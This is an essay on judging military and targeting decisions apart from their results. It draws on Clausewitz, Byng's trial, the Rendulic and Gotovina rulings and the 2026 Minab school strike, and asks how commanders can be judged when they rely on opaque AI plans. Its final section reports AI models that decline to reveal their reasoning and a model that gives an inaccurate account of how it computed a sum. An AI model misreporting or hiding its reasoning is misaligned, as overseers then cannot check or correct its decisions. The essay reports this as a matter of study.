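Nobody can judge a commander's method without knowing its purpose. Clausewitz gives the example of an attack that converges on the enemy from several sides, which can bring a greater victory but a less certain one. A commander who wants a great victory is right to choose it. Another might give identical orders to make victory more certain, but he would have misunderstood the method unless something unusual about the case supported him.

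Critics cannot judge a decision just by checking it against a rule, either. Dividing an attack may make success less likely in theory, but when a divided attack fails, the critic still has to show that the division caused the failure. He must also find out why the commander departed from the rule before blaming him. A rule against delay would therefore not be enough to condemn the wait at the river.

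The verdict may also depend on whether the critic considers a move's immediate aim or the wider war. In 1797 Napoleon Bonaparte advanced from the river Tagliamento in northern Italy against the Austrian Archduke Charles, hoping to force a battle before Charles received reinforcements from the Rhine. For that purpose the advance succeeded, since the outnumbered Archduke retreated and left the Alpine passes open. But the government in Paris knew that the French armies on the Rhine could not move for six weeks. The Austrians might have used that time to bring troops south and destroy Bonaparte, so from Paris the advance looked extremely hazardous.

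At a higher level still, it looks sensible again. There were no Austrian reserves between the Archduke and Vienna, and if Bonaparte had reason to think the Austrians would make peace to save their capital, he was right to threaten it. Clausewitz keeps moving to higher levels until he reaches an aim that needs no further justification, which for great decisions is often the peace itself. A wait that helped a corps cross a river could likewise ruin the campaign that the crossing was meant to serve.

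### The better plan at Mantua

Clausewitz also holds that nobody can fairly criticize a commander's choice until they have pointed out a better one. In the summer of 1796 Bonaparte was besieging the fortress of Mantua when an Austrian army approached in separate columns to relieve it. On 30 July he decided to give up the siege, march out with his whole force and beat the columns one at a time. He won brilliantly, and critics had only admiration for him. But he had to abandon his siege guns, which he could not replace during that campaign. The siege would soon have taken the town, which instead held out against a blockade for another six months.

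Clausewitz suggested an alternative to this delay, which other critics thought unavoidable because they could not think of anything better. He argued that Bonaparte might have stayed where he was behind lines of circumvallation, fortifications that face outwards to protect a besieging army from a relief force. Generals in the time of Louis XIV had often used them successfully, but a century later they were so unfashionable that nobody proposed them. Clausewitz thought that 40,000 of the best infantry in the world behind strong lines had little to fear from the 50,000 Austrians, who would probably not have dared to attack.

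Clausewitz would have preferred to defend the siege lines even if that was less likely to succeed than a battle in the open, because, as with lottery B, the prize was much bigger. Defending the lines might have led to the capture of Mantua, while winning a battle in the open would have done little to bring about the fortress's fall.

Clausewitz does not claim to have proved this, and he leaves open whether Bonaparte ever considered the lines. Clausewitz found no trace of the idea in the memoirs or any other source he knew. Bonaparte's orders on 30 July would have been the same whether he overlooked the lines or rejected them because he knew of some weakness that ruled them out, but in the second case the criticism would fail.

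A critic who proposes an alternative must also show why it is better. Clausewitz complains that military books are full of critics who fail to do this, which only leads other critics to propose plans of their own. He wants the comparison to rest on simple truths that settle the argument. He attempts such a comparison for February 1814, when Napoleon had beaten the Prussian commander Blücher and then turned away to attack the other main allied army, under Schwarzenberg.

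Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have pursued Blücher to the Rhine instead of turning against Schwarzenberg. Changing direction took time, and Blücher was the more enterprising opponent. Blücher's army was also close to defeat and had no significant reserves along its line of retreat. News of its destruction would have frightened Schwarzenberg's irresolute staff. Clausewitz is convinced that the allies would then have retreated behind the Rhine instead of marching on Paris. These are good reasons for preferring the pursuit, but they are weaker support for a claim about how the whole campaign would have ended. Such a claim requires methods of reconstruction that he did not have.

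The same rule would protect an AI strategist from careless criticism. Officers who dislike the 36-hour wait would have to show that another course, such as crossing after 12 hours, was better. They could try this without knowing the system's reasons, but they might leave out the fact that made the system reject the shorter wait.

### Lost motives and known endings

Clausewitz says that critics who praise or blame a commander should put themselves as nearly as possible in his position. They should establish everything he knew and all his motives, and ignore whatever he could not have known, above all the result. He admits that nobody can do this completely. Many small circumstances that affected events leave no trace, commanders sometimes conceal their motives, and some motives are too fleeting to be recorded. Memoirs can help, but their writers often treat these matters carelessly or misrepresent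 them.

Clausewitz wants the historian to stop where the evidence runs out, without drawing a conclusion. He thinks the real harm comes from forcing the known facts to explain everything, which gives them false importance. Officers might do this if they knew only that bridging equipment was on its way and decided that it must explain the 36 hours.

Critics also know facts that the commander had to guess, and Clausewitz doubts that they can ignore those facts when they ask what would have seemed probable at the time. He described hindsight bias more than 140 years before Fischhoff's experiments.

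He also doesn't think a critic should see the campaign only through the commander's eyes. A great general may be far more talented than the historian who studies him, and the historian may need the results to recognise what the general had seen. Reviewers of an AI strategist's plan could be in a similar position if the system planned better than they did. They would first need good evidence that it did, because otherwise they could excuse any lucky plan as the work of a superior mind.

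### When the result may stand in for proof

Clausewitz distinguishes between using a result to help understand what happened and using the result alone as evidence for or against a decision. He calls the second "judgment according to the result" and says that it is admissible, though it seems not to be. His main example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812.

The success of Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia depended on whether losing Moscow would make Tsar Alexander agree to peace. Alexander had made peace after his defeat at Friedland in 1807, and Emperor Francis of Austria had done so after Austerlitz in 1805 and Wagram in 1809. If Alexander refused, Napoleon would have to turn back, which would be a great strategic defeat even without the disasters that occurred on the retreat. But no historian can trace exactly how the defeated rulers reached their decisions.

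Clausewitz finds it most natural to say that Napoleon judged his opponents correctly in 1805, 1807 and 1809 and wrongly in 1812, and the only evidence for this is how the campaigns ended. He rejects the idea that the earlier campaigns were reckless and that Napoleon's luck ran out in 1812. He also rejects the excuse that the 1812 campaign deserved to succeed, because he does not think Alexander's firmness was unpredictable.

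Clausewitz limits this kind of judgment. The critic must first weigh everything that evidence and argument can reach, and use the result only to judge what remains hidden, chiefly the commander's intellectual powers. Where a commander has left something to chance, Clausewitz thinks that calling him right or wrong should mean little more than that we feel satisfied when his expectations come true and dissatisfied when they don't. He adds that people like to imagine a hidden connection between a general's luck and his genius, and do so more readily when he succeeds repeatedly.

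Baron and Hershey's argument supports part of this, since a result is a better clue when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. But four campaigns are a small sample, and if Alexander had not decided in advance what he would do, Napoleon's mistake might have been no worse than that of a forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of sunshine on a day when it rains. Clausewitz also had much other evidence about Napoleon and needed the result only for what that evidence could not settle. When no one can explain an AI's plan, nearly all the reasoning is hidden, and a judge would have to rely mostly on the result.

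### Good bets that lose

The American political scientist Richard Betts asked in 2000 whether anyone can tell skill from luck in strategy. Classics of Strategy's *Is Strategy an Illusion?* reports that he set out ten objections to the idea that leaders can use force rationally, and answered each of them. The piece discusses a review in which Karl Walling of the Naval War College assessed a later version of Betts's work.

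One objection is that nobody can judge beforehand which risks are reasonable, so observers call the winners wise once they know who won. Betts compares a strategist who wins with a 30 per cent chance of success with one who loses with a 40 per cent chance. If the stakes were the same, the loser made the better bet, but the winner will be called wise. Such reversals would be common, because if the two gambles were independent and only one succeeded, it would be the one with the worse odds about 39 per cent of the time. Historians also hardly ever know what the odds were.

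General Douglas MacArthur took two great risks within about ten weeks of the Korean War, and only the first succeeded. In September 1950, despite the doubts of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, he landed troops far behind the North Korean army at Inchon, a port with extreme tides. The landing succeeded, and his forces recaptured Seoul before the end of the month. He then advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, and in late November a large Chinese army drove his forces back in one of the worst American defeats of the century. Anyone who judged him by results would have to go from thinking him brilliant to thinking him foolish in those ten weeks.

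The two decisions are better compared by what MacArthur knew when he made them. When he landed at Inchon, most of the North Korean army was far away in the south-east, around Pusan. Before his last advance towards the Yalu, Chinese troops had already attacked his forces in late October and early November. The second gamble therefore looks worse on the information he had. This judgement still needs some caution, because warnings stand out more to people who know what followed.

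Winston Churchill's refusal to seek terms from Hitler in 1940 is a harder case. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite Betts's view that Churchill's reasons for preferring death to a negotiated settlement were highly debatable. They add that even enormous stakes do not justify national suicide, so a defence of the decision must weigh its risks and harms against its benefits. Britain survived, and by the end of 1941 both the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany. In the summer of 1940, Churchill hoped for American help but could not count on either country joining the war.

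President Lyndon Johnson also took a long shot because he thought the stakes were high, when he sent combat troops to Vietnam, but he has few admirers for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how much a critic would need to know to prove him wrong:

- the chance, on a rational view, that escalation would preserve a non-communist South Vietnam
- the costs that rational leaders would have expected the war to incur
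- the chance that the fall of Saigon would set off communist uprisings in other countries
- the cost to the United States if it did

Nobody can precisely estimate the odds of success, the benefit it would bring or the harm failure would do. Betts replies to the objection about luck that such uncertainty does not make all risks equally reasonable. A gamble at poor odds may be sensible if the benefit of success would far outweigh the harm from failure, and people can argue about both. Occasionally a decision is so bad that people can judge it without estimating the odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention the Charge of the Light Brigade, for which many historians blame a commander whose badly written orders led cavalry to attack an impregnable position.

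In less obvious cases, the argument may never be settled. In Task & Purpose's *Edgar On Strategy (Part XIV)*, Charles Zug points out that one person can always claim that a better choice was knowable, another can deny it, and neither can prove the other wrong. He describes the Athenian general Alcibiades, who in 406 BC briefly left his deputy Antiochus in charge and forbade him to attack the Spartans. Antiochus attacked anyway and lost, and the Athenians dismissed Alcibiades. Whether Alcibiades deserved to be dismissed depends on what he knew about Antiochus when he left him in charge. An inquiry into the commander at the river would likewise have to examine what he knew about his AI system when he decided to rely on it.

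Betts next considers the objection that results in war do not follow plans, because too many causes interact for anyone to control them. If that were wholly true, praising or blaming a plan would be pointless. Betts replies that such disorder is common in war but not complete. If nobody could predict anything, nobody would have a reason to prefer one plan to another, or even peace to war.

The ten objections still leave him cautious. According to Classics of Strategy, he thinks leaders should avoid war unless the stakes are extraordinarily high and the chances of success are reasonable, and should keep their plans simple so that fewer parts can interfere with one another. A staff can check whether an AI's plan is simple even if no one can explain it, by counting the units that have to arrive on time for it to work.

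### Whether careful procedure helps

A historian who cannot recover the odds can still ask whether a leader deliberated carefully. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that careful deliberation does not obviously lead to better choices in foreign policy. Their main example is Sadat's attack on Israel in 1973. Sadat ignored advice, and the details make his procedure look even worse. His war minister was so sceptical that he refused to draw up plans for the attack, and lost his post. The vice-president, the naval commander, the defence intelligence staff and two of the top ground commanders also objected. Sadat did not tell his National Defense Council about the early planning because he knew that his security team overwhelmingly thought the idea unworkable.

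By the end of the war, Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal and encircled one of Sadat's armies, though Egyptian troops still held ground on the east bank. The war still opened the way to the negotiations Sadat wanted, and Egypt later recovered the Sinai peninsula by treaty. By one account, he had put his chance of success as high as 30 per cent, which would mean he knew the attack was likely to fail. Friedman and Zeckhauser credit him only with relative foresight, meaning that he anticipated the consequences better than others with similar information, and they do not say he was right to attack.

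Some scholars think careful procedure can do harm. Dominic Johnson argues that biases such as overconfidence can give leaders an advantage over more careful opponents. Others worry that formal methods of analysis suppress the intuition of intelligence analysts.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987), which studied how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. The paper looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making identified earlier by Janis and Leon Mann, including considering too few alternatives, searching badly for information and neglecting the risks of the favoured option. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises whose handling showed many symptoms tended to end worse on both counts.

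The original study's main weakness is its evidence about procedure. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19, and argued that the study had relied on sources that newer evidence showed to be incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Since scholars disagreed about how well Kennedy's advisers had deliberated, the study's scores for less well-documented crises are presumably no more reliable.

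Schafer and Crichlow (2002) later examined a larger set of cases in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They asked 21 foreign-policy experts to score the results of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. The structure of the leader's advisory group and the way it handled information were both related to how well the decisions turned out. Stress and shortage of time made very little difference. This counts against the rival explanation that pressure causes both poor deliberation and bad results, although some problems may be difficult in ways that neither stress nor time captures.

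Outcome bias could have affected both studies. The researchers judged procedure from accounts by people who usually knew how the crisis had ended and who may notice more carelessness before a failure. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also object that ratings of success depend on the experts' own values. Still, two studies of different sets of cases found the same pattern, and the evidence on the whole favours careful procedure. It concerns averages and groups of human advisers, so it cannot show that Sadat decided badly.

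The officers at the river could look for most of the seven symptoms in their own headquarters, but not in the system's calculations. They could ask whether anyone had requested alternatives to the plan, sought objections to it or examined its risks before the commander approved it.

### The execution of Admiral Byng

A court has to reach a verdict even in a case that historians could leave undecided. In 1756 the British government sent Admiral John Byng to save the Mediterranean island of Minorca from a French invasion. According to HistoryNet, his orders were to "use all possible means in your power for its relief". Byng thought that his force was too weak and that Gibraltar was more important, and he refused to take soldiers from Gibraltar to reinforce the main fort on Minorca. On 20 May he fought an indecisive battle in which several of his ships, including his own, never came within effective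 range. After consulting his senior captains he sailed back to Gibraltar, and the fort surrendered about a month later.

The navy tried him under the twelfth of the 1749 *Articles of War*, which applied to anyone who "through cowardice, negligence, or disaffection" held back from a fight or did not do his utmost against the enemy. The article did not make defeat a crime, and a court had to establish both what an officer had done and why.

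Tobias Smollett's *Trial of Admiral Byng* describes how the court judged Byng's conduct. The judges agreed unanimously on 37 resolutions, and found that he had not done his utmost to destroy the French ships, help the British ships already fighting, or relieve the fort. But officers who had stood near him testified that he showed no fear or confusion and gave his orders calmly and clearly. The court concluded that neither cowardice nor disaffection explained his conduct.

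That left negligence, which the court did not mention in its findings. Its members wrote to the Admiralty that the article required death even for "an error in judgment", and begged it to ask the king for mercy. The Admiralty told the king that it doubted the sentence was legal, because the court had not expressly found negligence. He referred the question to twelve judges, who unanimously upheld the sentence. According to the Gazette's *This month in history*, William Pitt told the king that the House of Commons was inclined towards mercy, but the king refused. Marines shot Byng on the deck of a warship on 14 March 1757.

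The court took care to judge Byng's conduct apart from the defeat, but he was on trial because of the defeat. The Duke of Newcastle, who was prime minister when Minorca fell, promised before the trial that Byng would be "hanged directly". His government had reasons to want a culprit. Clowes, in *The Royal Navy*, judges the government very negligent over Minorca because it had received intelligence as early as October 1755 that the French were preparing an expedition against the island. If the fort had held out, Byng might never have had to explain why his flagship stayed out of range.

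A parliamentary amendment in 1779 let courts impose lesser punishments under the twelfth article. The *Naval Discipline Act 1860* set different penalties for the same failure in battle, depending on whether an officer had acted traitorously, from cowardice, or from negligence or some other fault.

Byng's death may also have changed how other officers fought. HistoryNet describes naval commanders who took great risks to avoid any comparison with him, and cites Edward Hawke's attack on the French in dangerous weather at Quiberon Bay in 1759. Levy worried that commanders who expect to be judged in hindsight will become too cautious, but the twelfth article gave officers a reason to attack because it punished holding back. It is hard to say how many British victories Byng's death contributed to, since the navy had other advantages over its enemies.

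### The record a judge needs

Byng's judges had his orders, the testimony of the officers around him and his own defence. Forces News' *Admiral Byng Executed For Not Trying Hard Enough* reports that more than two centuries later, his family asked the Ministry of Defence to pardon him on the basis of new evidence. They could dispute the verdict because the court had recorded its findings.

Judging a decision apart from its result requires a record of the decision-maker's aims, information and options. Without knowing the aims, nobody can say whether a converging attack was a mistake. The case against MacArthur's advance to the Yalu depends on what he knew about the Chinese army, and judging Bonaparte fairly at Mantua requires knowing whether he had considered staying behind fortified lines.

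At the river, the headquarters could keep the first two parts of this record by saving the staff's request and the log of reports. To record the options, it would need to know which other courses of action the system compared and why it rejected them. The staff could write down the alternatives they had considered, but those might not include the strongest alternative to the 36-hour wait.

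## How the law of war judges an attack by the decision

Clausewitz advised historians to set aside what a commander could not have known. Judges must do so when they apply international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit what armed forces may do in war. A court may not convict a commander of an unlawful attack merely because the result was terrible, so it needs much the same record of his aims, information and options as a historian does.

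### The Rendulic ruling

The classic statement of the rule comes from the 1948 judgment of an American military tribunal at Nuremberg. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints this part of the judgment, which concerns Lothar Rendulic, a general who took drastic measures against a danger that turned out not to exist. Rendulic took command of a German army in Lapland in June 1944. That September Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave, an impossible deadline. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way out over some 1,000 kilometres of bad roads. In October Germany recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength.

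Rendulic expected the Soviets to follow him into Finnmark, the northernmost province of Norway, by road or by landing troops behind him from the sea. His men removed the inhabitants and destroyed their houses and the bridges, roads and ports. The damage was still visible three years later. The Soviet army did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it, and the prosecution called the destruction of Finnmark wanton. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the facts could well support the view that there had been no need for it. They still acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They found that he could honestly have concluded from what he saw that the destruction was urgently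 necessary, so he might have made a mistake but had not committed a crime.

Rendulic knew that the Soviets had ships and usable roads, but he had little information about their intentions, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges had more than his word that he feared an attack, because his army's gun emplacements and foxholes were still there. These were evidence of what the Germans expected in 1944, regardless of what happened afterwards.

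Ferdinand Jodl, one of the army's corps commanders in Lapland, disagreed with Rendulic. According to a trial transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project (1948), he testified that the order was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign rather than carry it out again. The judges could acquit Rendulic without deciding that Jodl was wrong. The transcript also contains an argument, apparently the prosecution's, that the Germans had ways of learning about the Soviet advance, because they had intercepted radio messages and questioned prisoners.

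The tribunal did not let military advantage excuse a breach of the law either. In the case of another defendant, Wilhelm List, the judges wrote that armies must obey the rules even if they lose a battle or a war by doing so. The tribunal convicted Rendulic on other charges and, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), sentenced him to twenty years.

### What a reasonable commander would have decided

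The judges in 1948 wrote mostly about whether a commander was honest. But an honest commander can still be careless, and later courts and governments have also required his judgment to be reasonable. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of it to Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the information available to him, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

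Governments describe the test in similar terms. When Britain ratified the main modern treaty on targeting in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* calls for decisions made in good faith and based on the available information.

In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (2024), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired US Army lawyer, describes the three rules the standard covers, all of which a commander must apply before anyone fires. Distinction means attacking only enemy fighters and military objectives. Precautions are feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians, such as checking the target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander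 anticipates.

A commander who applies these rules reasonably and turns out to be wrong has not broken the law. Corn defends this approach by arguing that nobody could meet a standard of perfect accuracy in war, and that judging attacks by their effects would encourage armies to hide among civilians. He also cites a German ruling on the bombing near Kunduz, which he reads as applying a test of whether the commander had acted honestly, reasonably and competently.

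The standard works best if reasonable commanders would mostly agree. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) tested this with legal and moral experts from 11 countries and military officers from two. The participants understood proportionality and paid attention to the relevant facts, but did not agree closely enough about particular attacks. In a borderline case, prosecution and defence could probably each find a respectable officer to support them. Broude and Levy found that knowing an attack's result can also sway the people judging it.

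### Crimes that need no victims

Corn divides war crimes into crimes of result and crimes of conduct. Wilful killing is a crime of result, since the prosecution must prove that someone died. Most crimes involving attacks are crimes of conduct. A commander who deliberately directs an attack at civilians is guilty under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) even if every shell misses. A commander who reasonably expected little harm to civilians may be innocent even if dozens die.

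The ICC also requires a guiltier state of mind than mere unreasonableness. The prosecution must prove that the commander intended to attack civilians, or knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. Corn holds that recklessness and gross negligence are not enough. National courts can punish less deliberate wrongs, but some of their offences require a result:

| Question for the court | State of mind | Must anyone have come to harm? |
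|---|---|---|
| Did the attack break the rules on targeting? | An unreasonable judgement is enough | No |
| Is the commander guilty at the ICC of attacking civilians? | Intent | No |
| Is he guilty at the ICC of an attack with excessive civilian harm? | Knowledge | No |
| Is he guilty of manslaughter under US military law? | Gross negligence is enough | Yes, someone must have died |

Other treaties give results more weight. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack on civilians is a "grave breach", the most serious kind of violation, only if it causes death or serious injury. Luck can therefore affect which crime a commander has committed, but he must still have made a guilty decision.

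### What a bad result can prove

Commanders rarely confess that they meant to kill civilians, so courts have to infer their state of mind from circumstantial evidence. Corn accepts that dead civilians and ruined houses are part of that evidence, and that they may be enough to justify an investigation or a charge. But judges can convict only if the evidence rules out every reasonable explanation except guilt, and the effects of an attack can seldom do that alone.

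They come closest when nothing in the area looked remotely like a military target and nothing suggests a genuine mistake. It is harder to prove that a commander knew the harm would be excessive, because the target had military value and the court has to consider how much. Corn gives the example of an enemy field kitchen in a school full of children. The kitchen is a lawful target, but feeding soldiers matters so little compared with the children's lives that a commander who knew they were there must have known the attack was excessive.

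In less obvious cases, Corn wants judges to look at what the commander believed about the enemy and what precautions he took, both in that attack and in his operations generally. They can also consider whether other suspicious attacks suggest a pattern, whether he investigated violations by his own troops, and whether he had a motive such as driving civilians out of the area. Hindsight makes the commander's beliefs hard to judge, because the court may confuse where the enemy was with where he reasonably thought it was.

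The commander's side may refuse to release records that contain some of the evidence. In his introduction, Corn asks whether this should ever justify an adverse inference, that is, assuming that the missing evidence counts against the accused, but he never answers the question.

People who have a record that clears them usually produce it, which is a common-sense reason to count a missing record against the accused. But military records normally belong to a government, which may be protecting a secret source or its own reputation, and a soldier on trial cannot force it to release them. The ICC's statute also forbids judges from holding an accused person's silence against him or shifting the burden of proof onto him.

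When an AI's plan cannot be explained, a commander may be unable to give reasons for it because nobody ever had any. A court could hardly draw conclusions from that failure, but it might fairly be suspicious of a headquarters that switched off its own log.

### The shell craters of Knin

Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal once tried to work out what gunners had aimed at from where their shells landed. In August 1995 Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin, a town held by Serb rebels, during an offensive to retake the region. Gotovina had ordered his artillery to attack the town, and a whole town is not a lawful target. His artillery commander testified that he had already picked out military targets in Knin, and took the order to mean those. Corn uses the order to show that even apparently direct evidence of intent may have an innocent explanation. (He was an expert witness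 for Gotovina's defence, so he is not a neutral observer.)

The trial judges' argument about the shells went roughly like this:

1. A shell aimed at a military target would land within 200 metres of it.
2. Many shells landed more than 200 metres from any known military target.
3. The gunners had therefore not aimed those shells at military targets.
4. So the Croatian forces had treated whole towns as targets, which made the attacks unlawful.

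In 2011 the trial judges convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years. On appeal, all five judges agreed the trial chamber had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre standard, because no evidence supported that figure and the chamber had not explained where it came from. Three held that the convictions could not stand without it, and acquitted him in November 2012. They also thought some of the shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles. The two dissenting judges believed that the rest of the evidence, including the order, was enough.

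An example with invented figures shows how much depended on the 200 metres. Suppose that gunners aim only at lawful targets, and that their shells scatter around each target in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in every direction. If half the shells land within 100 metres of the target, about 6 in 100 will land more than 200 metres away. With less accurate guns, half might land within 150 metres, and about 29 in 100 would then land beyond 200. A judge who found that many distant craters could be seeing evidence of a crime or the normal scatter of inaccurate guns.

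The officers at the river would have the same difficulty with a victory, because they do not know how often sound and unsound plans succeed.

### When the commander followed an opaque plan

The 36-hour wait at the river is not an attack, so the rules on targeting hardly apply to it. They would apply if the same plan also called for the corps to shell a grain store in a village on the far bank, again with no explanation anyone could follow. Suppose the commander approves this and the shells kill twenty villagers.

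Whether the AI strategist chose well is a separate question from whether the commander was reasonable to rely on it. A court can try only the commander, and might be able to reach a verdict without learning why the system picked the store.

If a drone had photographed ammunition lorries at the store, he would have his own reason to attack it, and it would matter much less that the system's reasons were hidden. Without such a reason, he finds proportionality particularly hard to judge, because he must weigh the likely harm to the villagers against a military advantage that nobody can describe to him.

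Test results would solve only part of this problem. If the system had correctly identified ammunition dumps in 95 of 100 trials, he would have some reason to think the store was one, provided the trials involved similar villages. He still would not know how much destroying it would help the crossing.

A court that wanted to judge his reliance on the system could examine:

- its testing, including whether anyone had tried it on targets like this one, how often it was wrong, and whether the commander had seen the results
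- its known limits, such as an inability to notice that a map or photograph was out of date
- any warnings, from the supplier or his own officers, and whether they reached him
- the time his staff had to check the target, and who had set the deadline.

The last item may matter a good deal. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites research at the University of Pennsylvania in which, when an AI assistant was wrong, people followed it about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of their following its mistaken advice. A court might reasonably doubt that a rushed approval involved much judgement, although the people studied were not soldiers choosing targets.

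The Nuremberg judges who acquitted Rendulic also held that the commander of an occupied territory must demand further reports if the ones he receives are incomplete, and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence. They were not writing about attacks, but a target listed without a reason is an incomplete report in much the same way. Asking the system for a reason might not help, because the reason it gives might have nothing to do with how it chose the target. The commander could instead send a drone to look at the store, or take it off the list.

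If he relied on a well-tested system, received no warnings and checked what he could, he may have acted reasonably even though the system's choice was bad. No court could then convict him for the mistake, even though it killed twenty villagers. If he had checked nothing and the store happened to be full of ammunition, he would have decided badly, but a prosecutor would probably never hear about it.

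People disagree about how far a commander may rely on such a system. Gupta reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that AI can inform the legal decision about a target but holds that it must not replace human judgement, or the human becomes a "rubber stamp". A commander who shelled the store only because the system recommended it would clearly fail this test. A US military directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves more room for argument, because the commander's lawyers could claim that a well-tested system needs less checking.

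They could add that commanders have always acted on information they could not check themselves, such as a report from a spy whose name the intelligence service keeps secret. But someone in the service can usually question the spy or compare his story with other sources, while with an opaque system, the headquarters may have nobody to question.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight and agree now which judgements should remain human. His proposal concerns policy and would not excuse a commander under existing law. Summers also notes that a lawful attack may still be unwise. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy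 adviser considers whether it should go ahead.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the decision is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, including some involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

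The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the New York Times found targeting staff had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images.

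The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. None of the accounts published by mid-October 2026 establishes that an AI nominated it. Bloomberg's sources do not identify who or what made the recommendation. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official cautioned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven had made it, since the site had probably been on American target lists for years.

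The officials say some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If nobody had told the staff that Maven would catch such errors, it would be hard to call their trust in it reasonable. Palantir has since added a function to look for such errors, according to a person familiar with the matter.

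The staff also had little time. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took several minutes with Maven, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They were hurrying because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have revealed the mistake. On Corn's approach, a missing precaution like this would count as evidence about the decision but would be far from proof that anyone intended to hit a school.

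In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks resulting in death, injury or damage. The finding therefore covers the result as well as the decision. It is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction. If "beyond negligence" means recklessness, it would also fall short of the intent or knowledge that the ICC requires.

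The White House rejected the report. Its spokeswoman said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials meant to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest. People involved in the investigation say it has been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position is that it is still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The delay may invite suspicion of the government, but it is not evidence against the officers who approved the target, because they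 do not control the report.

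## What is lost when the reasons cannot be read

The Pentagon can publish its report on Minab whenever it likes, because people and records can account for much of what happened there. The staff at the river have no such report to wait for, and their position suggests a discouraging argument:

1. To judge a decision apart from its result, people must know the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can know the reasons for an opaque plan.
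3. So people can judge an opaque plan only by its result.

If this is right, the staff will struggle to judge a plan, since a single victory or defeat is weak evidence about it. The commander is in a worse position because he has to approve the plan before there is any result. But the argument conflates several different obstacles, and its use of the word "reasons" is imprecise.

### Why the reasons may be out of reach

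Sometimes the reasons exist in a readable form, but the supplier hides them, perhaps because a rival could use them to train a cheaper copy of the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items designed to draw it out. Five other models never declined. The paper's definition of this kind of refusal was written after reading GPT-5's answers, which partly explains the lopsided score. An army can refuse to buy a system unless the contract gives it access to the system's reasons.

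A system may also misreport its reasons, even when nobody is withholding them. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced what happened inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. Some calculations roughly estimated the sum, while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

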